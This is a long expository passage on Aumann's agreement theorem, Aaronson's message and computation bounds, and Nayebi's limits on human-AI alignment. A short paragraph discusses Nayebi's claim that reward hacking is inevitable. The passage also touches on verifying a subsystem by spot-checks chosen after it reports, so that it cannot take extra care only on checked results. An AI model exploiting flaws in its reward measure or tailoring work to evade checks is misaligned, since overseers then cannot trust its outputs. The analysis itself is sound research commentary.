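The proof uses Cowen and Hanson's point that a speaker cannot predict whether the listener's next estimate will be above or below her own. In Aaronson's example, Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5 per cent, and Alice then says 90 per cent. She should expect his next estimate to average 90 per cent, rather than to rise only slightly from 5.

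To see why it holds, take all the states in which Alice would announce the same number a. The average of f over this group is a. After Bob hears her, his cells divide the group into smaller pieces, and his estimate b is the average of f over the piece he is in. Averaging b over the whole group must therefore give a.

Now average over every state. Within each group a is fixed and b averages a, so the mean of ab equals the mean of a². Expanding (b − a)² then gives

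mean of b² = mean of a² + mean of (b − a)².

So the listener's new mean squared estimate exceeds the speaker's by exactly the mean squared gap between the two estimates. If they don't (ε, δ)-agree, the gap is larger than ε with probability more than δ, so the mean squared gap is more than δε². Then Bob speaks, and Alice's new mean squared estimate exceeds his in the same way. Each message before agreement therefore raises the mean squared estimate by more than δε². Estimates between 0 and 1 cannot have a mean square above 1, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages.

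The four-state conversation follows this rule. Alice starts with an estimate of 1/2 in every state, so her mean squared estimate is 6/24.

| Announcement | Listener's new estimates in states 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Mean squared gap | Listener's mean squared estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's first | Bob: 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1 | 2/24 | 8/24 |
| Bob's first | Alice: 1/2, 1/2, 0, 1 | 1/24 | 9/24 |
| Alice's second | Bob: 1/2, 1/2, 0, 1 | 0 | 9/24 |

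Aaronson also describes the process as a random walk. While the two disagree by more than ε, the estimate moves up or down unpredictably in steps of about ε. It has to stay between 0 and 1, and a walk with steps of that size usually reaches one end after about 1/ε² steps.

The limit of 2,000 messages can be cut by a factor of four, to 500. The mean squared estimate starts no lower than the square of f's average and ends no higher than the average of f². The difference between these is the variance of f, which is at most 1/4 because f lies between 0 and 1.

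### Messages of two bits

An exact estimate is a real number, which could take any number of digits to write down, so a reasoner could in principle encode all its evidence in the later digits. To prevent this, Aaronson designed a version in which every message is "high", "low" or "medium", which takes only two bits.

In each message, the speaker compares their own estimate with that of an imagined listener, Charlie. He has the same prior as Alice and Bob and hears every message, but has no evidence of his own. Alice and Bob can both work out his estimate because they know everything he knows. On her turn, Alice says "high" if her estimate is more than ε/4 above Charlie's, "low" if it is more than ε/4 below, and "medium" otherwise. Bob does the same on his turn.

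If Alice's and Bob's estimates differ by more than ε, at least one of them differs from Charlie's by more than ε/2. Suppose Alice's does, and she says "high". Charlie's new estimate is an average of numbers that are all more than ε/4 above his old one, so it rises by more than ε/4, and his mean squared estimate grows. If Bob's estimate is the one that differs, he usually says "high" or "low" on the next turn. The exception is when Alice's message has already brought his and Charlie's estimates closer together, but then one of those estimates has moved, which also increases its mean square.

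The number of messages is still of order 1/(δε²), but the proof has a constant factor of 3,072, which Aaronson did not try to reduce. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 6 million messages, or 1.5 megabytes. Two subsystems with less evidence than that could send each other all of it. The guarantee is useful mainly when the evidence is very large or hard to put into a message, such as the information in a trained model's weights.

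### How much talk is unavoidable

Suppose Alice and Bob each hold a random number between 1 and 2ⁿ and want to estimate the average of the two as a fraction of 2ⁿ. Neither can estimate it well without the leading digits of the other's number, and Aaronson showed that each must send a number of bits of order log(1/ε). For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, each must send at least 8 bits, while the upper limit is 20 million messages. He left open whether any problem requires every protocol to use a number of bits closer to the upper limit.

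For the standard protocol itself, he found a problem that comes close. Alice holds a list of signs x₁, x₂, …, each +1 or −1, and Bob holds a similar list y₁, y₂, …. They want to know

1/2 + 2ε(x₁ + x₁y₁ + y₁x₂ + x₂y₂ + y₂x₃ + …),

cut off at 0 and 1. To begin with, Alice knows only the first term in the brackets, and every later term averages to zero for her because it contains an unknown sign of Bob's.

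This example uses ε = 0.05, so each term is worth 0.1, and ignores the cut-off. If x₁ is +1, Alice announces 0.6. Bob can then infer x₁ and therefore x₁y₁. If y₁ is +1, he moves from 0.5 to 0.7. When he announces this, Alice learns y₁ and therefore y₁x₂. If x₂ is −1, she moves back to 0.6. Each announcement settles one disagreement but creates another of the same size, until both lists run out.

The number of messages in this example grows almost as fast as 1/ε², but it is much smaller than the limit. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 1/2, Aaronson's construction forces about 1,900 messages, whereas the limit is 2 million.

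He also proposed an "attenuated" protocol for this problem that uses less communication. Each side sends one message containing its first k signs, but replaces the i-th sign with a coin flip with probability i/k, so later signs carry less and less information. Stopping abruptly would leave one disagreement of size 2ε, and the tapering is meant to split it into k disagreements of size 2ε/k that mostly cancel. Aaronson calculated that 8 ln(2/δ) signs from each side are enough, however small ε is. For δ = 0.05, that is 30 signs.

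That calculation appears to contain an error. It uses Bob's true signs in Alice's final estimate and her true signs in his, although each has received only noisy copies. If the formula uses the noisy copies instead, the typical gap after each sends 30 signs is about 8ε, larger than the 2ε they started with. The claimed saving depends on this step, but the lower limit for the standard protocol doesn't.

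Exact agreement can take 2n bits when each side holds n. Alice can send Bob all n of her bits, which lets him calculate f. But she doesn't know the answer until he sends it back, which may take another n bits. Even approximate agreement generally requires messages in both directions. Suppose Alice holds a random bit x, Bob holds a random bit y, and f is (2x + y)/3. If Alice sends Bob her bit, he will know f, but her own estimate will still be off by 1/6 until he replies.

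### Many reasoners on a network

An AI system may have many subsystems, each able to send messages only to some of the others. Rohit Parikh and Paul Krasucki proved in 1990 that the standard protocol still ends in agreement if every link stays in use and each reasoner has a route to every other.

Aaronson added a limit on the number of messages, which for N reasoners is of order Nd²/(δε²), where the diameter d is the largest number of links a message needs to get from one reasoner to another. His protocol picks one reasoner as a centre, then alternates between sending estimates outwards from the centre until they reach everyone and sending estimates back.

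The proof again uses mean squared estimates, this time tracking the lowest one in the network. If the estimates of two reasoners far apart in the network differ by ε, some pair of neighbours on the path between them must differ by at least ε/(2d), because the path has at most 2d links. When one of these neighbours sends a message to the other, the mean squared estimate rises by an amount of order δε²/d². After a further round of messages, every other reasoner's mean squared estimate is at least as high as the raised one. A round takes a few times N messages, which explains the factor N.

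If one of 100 reasoners is a hub linked to all the others, any message can reach its destination in two steps, so d = 2. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 100 × 4 × 2,000 = 800,000 messages. If the reasoners were instead linked in a line, d would be 99 and the formula would give about 2 billion. The proof also multiplies these figures by several hundred, so they show how the number of messages grows but are not strict limits.

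They also apply to each pair separately. Any given pair will probably agree, but with 4,950 pairs, some may well not. To have all 100 agree at once with probability 95 per cent, Aaronson would replace δ with δ/N², which multiplies the hub's 800,000 messages by 10,000, to 8 billion. A designer would do better to have the other 99 send their evidence to the hub, if they can express it. Messages can also travel in parallel, so agreement may take much less time than if they were sent one by one.

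All these limits depend on the common prior. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, drops that assumption and has the reasoners find a common prior as they talk. For two reasoners and one task, his upper limit is of order D + 1/(ε²δ²), where D is the number of states. With 20 yes-or-no facts on each side, D is about a trillion, so this limit loses the advantage of Aaronson's, which does not grow with the number of states.

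### Unlikely states and passing agreement

The δ in (ε, δ)-agreement is a probability under the reasoners' own prior. If the prior is badly wrong, the world may often be in one of the few states where they fail to agree. Aaronson therefore describes his result as showing that both sides enter the conversation expecting to agree. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) refers to a "common and correct prior" in this setting. Aumann's theorem requires only that the prior be common, but unless it is also correct, δ is a poor guide to how often real conversations will succeed.

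If the prior is only moderately wrong, with no state more than ten times as likely in reality as under the prior, the real chance of failure is at most 10δ. The reasoners can keep it at or below 5 per cent by setting δ to 0.005, which raises the limit from 2,000 messages to 20,000. There is no such remedy if the prior gives almost no probability to the situations that actually arise, which could happen if subsystems learned their shared prior from data unlike the conditions they now work in.

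This also explains how the long conversations that Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis construct, in which both people keep repeating their estimates, can exist. The mean squared gaps over a whole conversation add up to at most 1. Suppose that in some state Alice and Bob would keep announcing 3/4 and 1/4 for 1,000 messages. The squared gap is 1/4 each time, so the prior probability of that state is at most about 1 in 250, and neither of them should have expected such a conversation.

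On some inputs, the standard protocol can take a number of steps proportional to n even to reach approximate agreement. Aaronson conjectures that some problems require this many steps under every protocol if the reasoners must agree in all states.

Agreement can also be temporary. His limit guarantees only that (ε, δ)-agreement will occur at some step, and the next message may undo it. In one of Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's examples, two perfectly rational people make four consecutive announcements of 1/4 between them, and then both move to 3/4. The repeated announcements were still ruling out other states, as Alice's repeated 1/2 did. An engineer who stopped the conversation after the second 1/4 would have recorded agreement on 1/4 and missed the change to 3/4.

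The decision to stop can itself be informative. In *The Communication Cost of Agreement*, Aaronson (2004) imagines Alice announcing that they agree and can finish, and Bob replying that, given her wish to finish, he no longer agrees. Aaronson's solution is to choose the stopping step at random in advance. The probabilities that the reasoners disagree by more than ε at each step add up to at most 1/ε², so if they choose a step at random from the first 1/(δε²), their chance of disagreeing by more than ε at that step is at most δ. In the earlier example, they would pick a number between 1 and 2,000 before they start and stop at that step, whatever they have said by then.

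This makes it likely that they agree when they stop, but they might disagree again if they kept talking. Reaching an agreement that further messages can't change may take much longer. Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026) found in *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* that the number of rounds this takes can grow in proportion to the number of different observations each side might have made.

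## Counting the computation needed to agree

Even when a conversation takes only 2,000 messages, computing each message can be infeasible. Alice's estimate is an average over every state she considers possible, and if Bob holds n yes-or-no facts that she can't see, there may be 2ⁿ of those states. She also has to revise the average after each of Bob's messages. Aaronson proved that bounded reasoners can still hold such a conversation with an amount of computation that doesn't depend on n, but that amount is far beyond any real machine.

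### Why a random sample is not enough

Alice can easily make her first estimate of f, the quantity in question, by drawing 1,000 states at random from those she considers possible and averaging f over them. Her estimate will be within 0.05 of the exact answer about 99 times in 100, however many states there are.

The computation grows once Alice announces her average. Suppose she says 0.62. Bob has to work out in which of the states he considers possible she would have said that, and for each one he has to average over the states she would then consider possible. With 1,000 samples at each level, he needs a million samples. When he replies, Alice has to work out what he would have said in each of the states she considers possible, which depends on what he would have expected her to say, so she needs a billion. Each further message multiplies the number of samples by another 1,000.

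Reasoners with limited computing power could agree with almost no computation by ignoring their evidence. If Alice and Bob both simply answer 1/3, they agree before anyone speaks. Aaronson therefore wanted a conversation in which they make a "good-faith effort" to reason as Bayesians. Hanson had already studied reasoners of this kind, which he called Bayesian wannabes, but his theorem about them doesn't specify a conversation for them to follow.

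### Two subroutines

Aaronson gives each reasoner two subroutines. The first evaluates f in any given state. The second takes any evidence that either reasoner might have before the conversation, and draws random states from those that reasoner would then consider possible. He measures the computation a conversation needs by counting how often the reasoners use these subroutines, and ignores how the subroutines work internally.

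Aaronson justifies assuming these subroutines by arguing that Alice and Bob could hardly form an opinion without some such tools. He doesn't assume that they can reason about each other's opinions after a series of messages, because that is what he sets out to prove. The subroutines can be slightly inaccurate, but they must be fast, since n may be enormous. Aaronson suggests a running time that grows only with the logarithm of n, on many parallel processors. He compares this to the way people go straight to the relevant facts without reviewing everything they know.

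### Thresholds and noise

Sampling gives approximate answers, but the earlier protocols can require exact ones. In the two-bit version, Alice says "high" if her estimate is above a certain threshold. If the exact figure is a millionth above the threshold, she needs hundreds of billions of samples to tell which side it is on. Aaronson notes that one can construct problems in which the distance from the threshold is usually exponentially small in n, so she would have to evaluate f exponentially many times. She can't guess, because Bob will draw different conclusions from "high" and "medium".

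Aaronson's solution is to have everyone blur their messages, including ideal Bayesians with unlimited computing power. Alice rounds her estimate to a fine grid, adds a small random error and announces the result. The error follows a triangular distribution, in which zero is the most likely value and the probability falls linearly to zero at a distance w on either side. Aaronson sets w between ε/50 and ε/40, which is about 0.002 when ε is 0.1.

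Small errors in Alice's estimate now have little effect on her announcements. If a bounded Alice's estimate is off by 0.00002, the distribution of her announcements overlaps an ideal Alice's by about 99 per cent. She needs about 600 million samples for that accuracy, but the number no longer depends on how close she is to a threshold.

The shape of the noise matters because Bob must judge how likely Alice was to send a given message in each state. If the noise were uniform, its probability would drop abruptly to zero at the edges, and a tiny error in Bob's calculation could make him rule out a possible state. With triangular noise, the probability falls to zero gradually. Bell-shaped noise would work too, though Aaronson found it harder to analyse.

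The blurred conversation still reaches (ε, δ)-agreement within 2/(δε²) messages, or 4,000 for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, twice the limit for exact announcements. The proof again follows Charlie, the imagined listener who has no evidence of his own. Each message is within 2w of the speaker's estimate, so Charlie's estimate after hearing it is within 4w of the speaker's, and 4w is at most ε/10. If Alice and Bob differ by more than ε, Charlie's estimate must move by more than 0.8ε between hearing one and hearing the other. Each message before agreement therefore adds more than 0.64δε² to his mean squared estimate, which limits the number of messages as before.

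### Simulating the conversation

Before they talk, each reasoner builds a tree of imagined states. Alice samples K states that she considers possible. For each one, she samples K states that Bob would consider possible if it were the true state, then K states that Alice would consider possible in each of those, and so on. The tree has one level for every message in the conversation. If K is 10, three levels take 1,110 samples.

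They use the trees to interpret each other's announcements. Suppose Alice announces 0.600 and w is 0.002. Bob has three sampled states, and he uses the next level of his tree to calculate that she would have estimated 0.6005 in the first, 0.6015 in the second and 0.700 in the third. The triangular noise gives these states weights of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. If f is 1 in the first state and 0 in the others, Bob's new estimate is 0.75. He blurs and announces it, and Alice does the same calculation with her own tree.

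To test whether this counts as Bayesian reasoning, Aaronson imagines a referee with unlimited computing power who knows the true state and reads the whole transcript. The referee must decide whether the speakers were ideal Bayesians or bounded reasoners imitating them. The imitation succeeds if, for every yes-or-no test the referee might apply, the probability of a "yes" differs between the two cases by at most ζ. Alice and Bob can make ζ as small as they like by taking more samples. Aaronson justifies this test with Turing's argument that a perfect simulation of thinking is thinking.

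This standard is demanding because the referee could check whether two successive announcements are close together, so a pair that passes must come to agree almost as reliably as ideal Bayesians do. The standard also removes a worry about common knowledge. If Alice has unlimited computing power and learns that Bob doesn't, she has almost no reason to treat his messages differently, because his limit barely changes their distribution.

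### What the simulation costs

Only a small share of the sampled states will fit any given message, and fewer still will fit a long series of them, so K has to be huge. Let R be the number of messages. Aaronson's proof needs K to be of order (11/w)^(R²)/ζ², and a tree with R levels contains about K^R samples. The exponent therefore grows with R³. Since R is about 2/(δε²), the number of subroutine calls is of order

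exp( 8 ln(550/ε) / (δ³ε⁶) + 4 ln(1/ζ) / (δε²) ).

The number of facts, n, doesn't appear in Aaronson's formula. But for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, 1/(δ³ε⁶) is 8 billion. With the constants, the exponent is about 550 billion, and the number of calls has about 240 billion digits. Even if Alice and Bob only want to come within 1/2 of each other half the time, the formula gives more than 2^36,864 calls, a number with about 11,000 digits.

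The first of his two replies is that computer scientists often find an impractically slow method before they find a practical one. He conjectures that 1/(δ³ε⁶) could be reduced to 1/(δ²ε⁴) or even 1/(δε²). In the example, the best of these would give an exponent of 2,000, ignoring constants, so the number of calls would still have 869 digits.

The second reply is more promising. The trees are so large because Alice can sample only from the states she considered possible before the conversation, and then has to discard nearly all of them. If she could directly sample states that fit everything said so far, she could average over them to get her current estimate, and the computation needed would grow as a power of 1/ε and 1/δ. Aaronson thinks real reasoners probably have some of this ability, since they have had conversations before. A language model that reads a transcript and gives an estimate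 is attempting something similar in one step, but its answer isn't guaranteed to be the Bayesian one.

### Sampling someone else's possible states

Aaronson assumes that Alice can sample the states Bob would consider possible, which he calls debatable. He defends this as a version of Aumann's assumption that the partitions are common knowledge. If Alice knows as well as Bob does which states he considers possible, there's no particular reason she should be worse at sampling them. People do something like this whenever they try to imagine what another person is thinking.

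But a bounded reasoner can know a set, even her own set of possible states, without being able to sample from it. Suppose Alice multiplies two large primes and Bob sees only the product. An ideal Bayesian in Bob's place would know the primes at once, because only one pair gives that product. Bob would have to factor the number to find his single possible state, and no published method does that quickly on an ordinary computer once the primes are large enough. Aaronson's procedure couldn't start, although Alice could solve the problem by sending Bob one of the primes, which he could check with a single division.

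Specialised subsystems face a milder form of the problem. If one reads medical scans and the other reads blood tests, the second has to generate realistic scans for a given blood test, in the right proportions. For each scan, it then has to generate the blood tests its partner would expect. Two copies of one model have an easier task, because each can run itself on a hypothetical input to find out what the other would conclude. Each still needs a good estimate of which inputs the other probably received.

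### Many objectives and no common prior

An AI system may have more than two reasoners and more than one question to settle. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, the latest version of the 2025 paper on human-AI alignment, Nayebi (2026) considers N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy. Each objective has at most D states and a function f that scores each state between 0 and 1. The agents may have different priors. They succeed if every pair reaches (ε, δ)-agreement on every objective.

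Nayebi's most general result is a lower bound on communication. For some problems with N agents and M objectives, every protocol needs at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits, even if the agents have unlimited computing power. For ten agents, five objectives and ε = 0.1, that is only about 1,700 bits, ignoring constants. The bound becomes a serious obstacle if M is enormous, for instance if there is a separate objective for every state of a complex world. Nayebi concludes that nobody can align a system to "all human values" at once.

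The N² in this limit may be too high. In the 2025 version, Nayebi adds up the bits needed by each pair of agents, but a single message can serve many pairs. If 100 agents each hold one number and want to know the average, 99 of them can send their numbers to the last, who sends the average back to each of them. That takes 198 messages, far fewer than the 4,950 pairs.

Nayebi's upper limit on the number of messages is of order

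MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

The first term counts the messages needed to find a common prior. New information may take about N messages to reach an agent whom it surprises, and each of the N partitions can split fewer than D times. The second term covers the worst case for Aaronson's network protocol, where the agents form a ring and must all agree on everything at once. For the ten agents above with δ = 0.05, the second term alone is 50 trillion, far above the lower limit of 1,700 bits.

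The first stage can't work for every group. Suppose Bob's prior gives state 1 double weight. Once he and Alice both know only that the state is 1 or 2, Bob gives state 1 a probability of 2/3 and Alice gives it 1/2. Nayebi assumes that agents who disagree will soon receive a surprising message. That follows from Aumann's theorem if they have a common prior, but Alice and Bob don't, and neither has anything left to tell the other. The only prior that fits both of their beliefs gives states 1 and 2 probability zero, even though state 1 is the true state. The upper limit therefore needs an extra condition, such as that the agents' combined evidence identifies the state.

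When exchanging information does settle the state, D can greatly overstate the difficulty of agreeing. Two reasoners with 20 yes-or-no facts each can exchange them all in 40 bits, even though D is about a trillion. Both then know the state and the value of f, whatever their priors were.

Nayebi also proves a lower bound that grows with D, of order MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) bits, where ν measures how far apart the priors are. It applies to protocols in which no single bit may change the relative likelihood of two states by more than a fixed factor, so an agent cannot state a fact outright. The agents must also reconcile their priors first, using Hellman and Samet's conditions on ratios of probabilities. The proof assumes partitions in which exactly one chain of cells links any two states. By Hellman and Samet's theorem, any beliefs on such partitions already fit a common prior, so it is unclear why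 the agents would need a long conversation to find one.

### Nayebi's bounded agents

For agents with limited computing power, Nayebi adapts Aaronson's two subroutines, sampling trees and triangular noise. Finding a common prior takes time at most exponential in N²D, and the conversation that follows takes time at most exponential in M²N⁷/(δε)². If the states are combinations of n facts, D is exponential in n, so the first limit is doubly exponential in n. Agents who already share a prior skip the first step, which is why the time Aaronson's method needs doesn't depend on the number of states.

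Nayebi also calculates an upper limit on the computation needed by two agents who share a prior, have one objective, accept ε = δ = 1/2 and must pass a lenient version of the referee's test. The limit, counted in subroutine calls, has about 19 trillion digits, and he compares it with the number of atoms in the universe, which has 80. For the same tolerances, Aaronson's formula gives an upper limit with roughly 11,000 digits. The two limits differ because the proofs handle the general case differently, so neither measures how hard agreement is.

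The only lower bound for bounded agents concerns rare events. Nayebi shows that some pairs of agents whose priors differ by ν need at least about 1/ν samples before the first message, if they use sampling trees. He then chooses a case where ν is about e^(−D), so the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of states, D. With 100 states, the agents need more than 10^43 samples. Agents who could read a list of the 100 probabilities wouldn't need any, so the result depends on the agents learning about the prior only through samples. Also, priors this close can produce a noticeable disagreement only in situations that both agents consider almost impossible.

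Such situations can still matter if they are dangerous enough. Nayebi concludes from this result that "reward hacking is globally inevitable" in large state spaces, meaning that AI systems will exploit flaws in the measure used to reward them. The argument supports only the narrower claim that someone who checks a system on random cases will probably miss a one-in-a-million failure unless they check about a million cases. It doesn't show that the system will find and exploit the failure. The argument also supports his advice to concentrate checks on the states where mistakes would be most harmful.

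### What more computing would change

With unlimited computing power, Alice and Bob could calculate every average exactly, without samples or noise. A faster machine hardly helps with Aaronson's procedure, since even one a trillion times faster would remove only 12 of the 240 billion digits in the running time. Real progress would require a better method, or problems whose structure lets the reasoners ignore most of the states.

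Other obstacles remain however much either side can compute. Alice cannot substitute calculation for a fact that only Bob has seen, or calculate what sort of evidence he receives if nobody has told her. More computing would not reconcile different priors either.

### Agreement as a model of alignment

Nayebi anticipates the objection that neither people nor AI systems are perfect Bayesians with perfect communication. He replies that the ideal case is worth studying because, if alignment is hard even there, it can only be harder in practice. In a June 2026 talk, he drew the practical lesson that we should avoid whatever is already inefficient for ideal, cooperative agents.

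The reply works for the general lower limit, which covers every protocol and so applies to real systems that must meet the same standard on the same problems. But the limit concerns the hardest problems, and the objectives people care about may be easier. Less rational agents also don't always find agreement harder, since two that ignore their evidence can agree at once. The enormous amounts of computation for bounded agents come from requiring them to imitate ideal Bayesians, which an engineer may not need.

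A different objection is that alignment concerns what an AI system does, whereas agreement concerns what it estimates. Nayebi can partly answer this, because f can stand for whether a given action is best, so the agents have to agree about actions. But his definition doesn't require the shared answer to be correct, or the AI to act on it. A person and an AI could satisfy it while making the same mistake. An AI could also fail Nayebi's test while doing exactly what its operators wanted, for example if it shuts down when told to but still estimates that the shutdown is a mistake.

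## Handling unequal computing power and errors of reasoning

Aaronson's simulation of an ideal Bayesian conversation takes more computing power than anyone has, so real reasoners have to work with estimates that contain mistakes. Alice may accept that Bob has seen more evidence than she has and still think he miscalculated.

### Hanson's theorem on would-be Bayesians

Cowen and Hanson define a "Bayesian wannabe" as someone with limited computing power who can imagine being a perfect Bayesian, and who wants her estimates to be as close as possible to those she would make if she were one. Her error is the difference between the two. In *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?*, Hanson (2003) considers two wannabes who want to use a common prior but can't do all the calculations. He proves that they can agree to disagree about a quantity only if they also agree to disagree,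 to a similar degree, about an average error.

The theorem applies only if the two reasoners agree that their estimates pass certain easily computed consistency checks. A simplified version of the argument needs only two. First, a reasoner who thinks her estimates are too high on average by some amount lowers them by that amount, so she then estimates her average error at zero. Second, her estimate of a difference between two quantities equals the difference between her estimates of them.

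Let M be the set of states from Aumann's proof, throughout which Alice's estimate is a and Bob's is b. Let x be the average of the quantity over M under the common prior. By the summing step in Aumann's proof, if either of them were a perfect Bayesian, their estimates would average x over M, so Alice's average error is a − x and Bob's is b − x. By the first check, Alice puts her own average error at zero, so she must estimate x at a. By the second check, she puts Bob's average error at b − a, while Bob puts it at zero. They therefore disagree about Bob's average error by exactly as much as they disagree about the quantity itself. For example, if a is 0.7 and b is 0.4, Alice thinks Bob's estimates are 0.3 too low on average, while Bob thinks they are right on average.

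But private evidence is irrelevant to the second dispute. The average x is the same whichever state in M is true, so Alice could in principle calculate it without using her observations. Hanson calls such quantities state-independent, and takes the result to suggest that these disagreements don't fundamentally come from different information. In *Re: Opinions as Evidence*, a mailing-list message announcing the first draft, Hanson (1997) gave the paper the blunter title "Disagreements are about Computation, Not Information".

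Aaronson objects that two wannabes might agree about every state-independent quantity and still not know what to say to each other to reach agreement about the rest. Also, although x can be calculated in principle, doing so means averaging over every state in M, which may be harder than answering the question they started with.

The theorem is more useful for diagnosis. If we know two subsystems are meant to use the same prior, and they pass the checks but still openly disagree, more data about the world may not address the cause. An engineer should examine how each one calculates and what it believes about the other's calculations.

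### Three observations against ninety-nine

Suppose Alice and Bob want to estimate a quantity θ. Their common prior over θ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Each observation equals θ plus independent normal noise, also with variance 1. Because the two variances are equal, the prior counts as much as one observation of 0, so the Bayesian estimate is the sum of the observations divided by one more than their number.

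Alice has 3 observations that average 1.0, and estimates 3/4 = 0.75. Bob has 99 that average 0.2, and estimates 19.8/100 = 0.198. Each knows how many observations the other has. When they exchange estimates, Alice can work out that Bob's average was 0.2, and Bob can work out that hers was 1.0. Both then calculate (3 + 19.8)/103 = 0.221, so they agree after one exchange. Alice's estimate changes far more than Bob's because he had far more data.

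Now suppose Alice thinks that Bob makes mistakes when he averages his observations, and that these mistakes add a random error with mean 0 and variance v to his average. Bob's average then deserves the weight of

w = 1 / (1/99 + v)

observations, and Alice's new estimate is (3 + 0.2w)/(4 + w).

| Variance v that Alice assigns to Bob's error | Observations that Bob's average is worth to her | Alice's estimate after the exchange |
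|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 0.221 |
| 0.01 | 49.7 | 0.241 |
| 0.1 | 9.1 | 0.368 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.569 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.689 |

If v is 0.5, Alice treats Bob's 99 observations as if they were about two and settles on an estimate of 0.569. Bob thinks his calculation adds no error, so he stays at 0.221. He already knows everything he could learn about θ from Alice's observations, and she knows what he reported. If each also knows what the other assumes about Bob's error, repeating their estimates won't change either one.

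They now disagree about Bob's reliability, as we would expect from Hanson's theorem. Alice thinks Bob's mistakes average out overall. But in cases like this one, where his average is 0.8 below hers, she expects his final estimate to be too low by 0.348 on average, while Bob expects it to be right on average. This difference is the gap between 0.569 and 0.221.

The observations they are arguing over are weak evidence about whether Bob makes errors. Averages as far apart as 1.0 and 0.2 are only about 1.1 times as likely if Bob's error has variance 0.5 as if he makes no error, so this one case gives neither side much reason to change its view.

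Alice and Bob remain apart because they disagree about the error in Bob's average, not because of the error itself. If Bob accepted that the error had a variance of 0.5, he would move to 0.569 as well, and if Alice accepted that there was no error, she would move to 0.221. Pawlowitsch and colleagues can prove that reasoners approach agreement despite noisy messages because both sides in their model, unlike Alice and Bob, use the same probabilities for everything, including the noise.

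### Finding out who is reliable

In an example from Cowen and Hanson, John and Mary both see a car speed away, and Mary has perfect eyesight while John is nearsighted. Mary can reasonably give more weight to what she saw, but then John should give her observation more weight too. If they agree on the weights, they will agree about the car. If they aren't sure who sees better, they can pool what they know about that too, such as which of them wears glasses.

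The weights are easiest to find when the errors come only from limited computing power. Suppose Alice and Bob have the same information and each estimates a probability by random sampling, Alice with 100 samples and Bob with 10,000. Her typical error is at most 0.05 and his is at most 0.005. Both can work out these bounds from the sample sizes alone. They should pool their samples, which gives Bob's estimate 99 per cent of the weight, and Alice would lose very little accuracy by adopting his number.

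A faulty reasoning method is harder to correct for than limited computing power, because nobody can infer the size of its error from the computing budget. However, Hanson's theorem traces the dispute to an average error, which one can often estimate from a sample of cases. This suggests keeping records of each side's accuracy.

The records should cover how each side did in cases where the two disagreed. Bob's average error across all his work could be zero even if Alice is right about him, since she thinks his mistakes cancel out overall. The informative cases are those in which his average came out about 0.8 below hers. If she is right, the true values in those cases were about 0.35 above Bob's final estimates on average, with a typical scatter of 0.41. If he is right, they were centred on his estimates, with a scatter of only 0.10. A dozen such cases would usually be enough to tell who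 is right.

True values often arrive late or not at all. Alice can then recompute a sample of Bob's results from the same data, even if she lacks the computing power to recompute them all. She should choose the sample after he has reported, so that he can't take extra care over the results she will check. She also needs a different method or program, because a copy of Bob's program would reproduce any bug in it and her results would still match his.

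How many of Bob's results Alice has to recompute depends on the kind of mistakes she suspects. If every one of his averages is a little off, a few checks will reveal it. But an error variance of 0.5 could also come from a 1-in-200 chance that each average is wrong by 10. Twenty checks would then find no mistakes about 90 per cent of the time, and Alice would need about 600 to have a 95 per cent chance of catching one. Large mistakes are often easy to recognise, though. If Alice suspected these rare, large errors and Bob reported an average of 0.2, she would move almost all the way to 0.221, because a mistake would mean the real average was about 10 or −10, which her prior and her own data make almost impossible.

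Once the records are good enough, the side with less computing power can defer to the other without repeating its work. If Alice concludes from the records that v is at most 0.01, her final estimate will be no higher than 0.241, which is within 0.02 of Bob's. She may well decide that closing the remaining gap isn't worth the computing time.

If she defers to Bob, it should be because of his track record rather than his computing budget. A program with a bug can process a million observations and still get the average wrong. Longer reasoning can also entrench a language model's first opinion, as He and colleagues found. When two copies of a model differ only in how long they reason, someone still has to check whether longer reasoning improves answers to the kind of question at issue.

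Bob should treat himself the same way. Cowen and Hanson compare a mind with a "rational core" to a company whose employees are often irrational but whose chief executive treats their reports as data and corrects for their biases. The corrections will often be wrong, but the company's official statements can still be rational. The equivalent in an AI system would be a component that weights each subsystem's output, and its own calculations, based on past errors.

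It may be simpler for Bob to send less-processed information, so that Alice doesn't have to judge his reliability. She can add up 99 numbers herself. If there is too much data for that, Bob can send totals for separate batches, and she can check some of them. *Diverging Opinions* (Andreoni and Mylovanov, 2012) reports an experiment with human subjects which suggests that the form in which people receive information can matter a good deal. The subjects had enough information to agree but kept disagreeing. They discounted information when it reached them through other people's actions, but not when they saw it directly. Andreoni and Mylovanov suggest that people are too sceptical of each other's skill at making decisions.

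### When there is no track record

Track records help little with questions that are the first of their kind or whose answers nobody will ever learn. Suppose two subsystems disagree about which of two research plans is better, and their operator can carry out only one. The result won't show how well the other plan would have done. A track record from other tasks helps only if the subsystem makes similar errors on the new task, and a subsystem that is accurate on thousands of short coding problems may be poor at judging a year-long plan.

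Without relevant records, Alice and Bob must rely on their prior opinions of each other's competence, which brings back the difficulties with priors. People tend to rate themselves too highly. Cowen and Hanson cite a survey in which 94 per cent of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. They argue that Mary has no good reason to favour her own observation simply because it is hers. Bob likewise has no good reason to assume that his calculations contain no error simply because they are his, but he still doesn't know what variance to assume instead. If he and Alice split the difference at 0.25, they will agree on a number that neither has evidence for.

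When nobody knows which way of thinking about a problem is most reliable, Cowen and Hanson recommend averaging over many. A person's estimate depends partly on her style of analysis, her assumptions and what she has been thinking about lately. Bob's opinion is therefore useful to Alice even if he has no information that she lacks, because he approached the problem differently. The same reasoning counts against relying on several copies of one model with similar prompts, since they probably share many errors and will agree on the ones they share.

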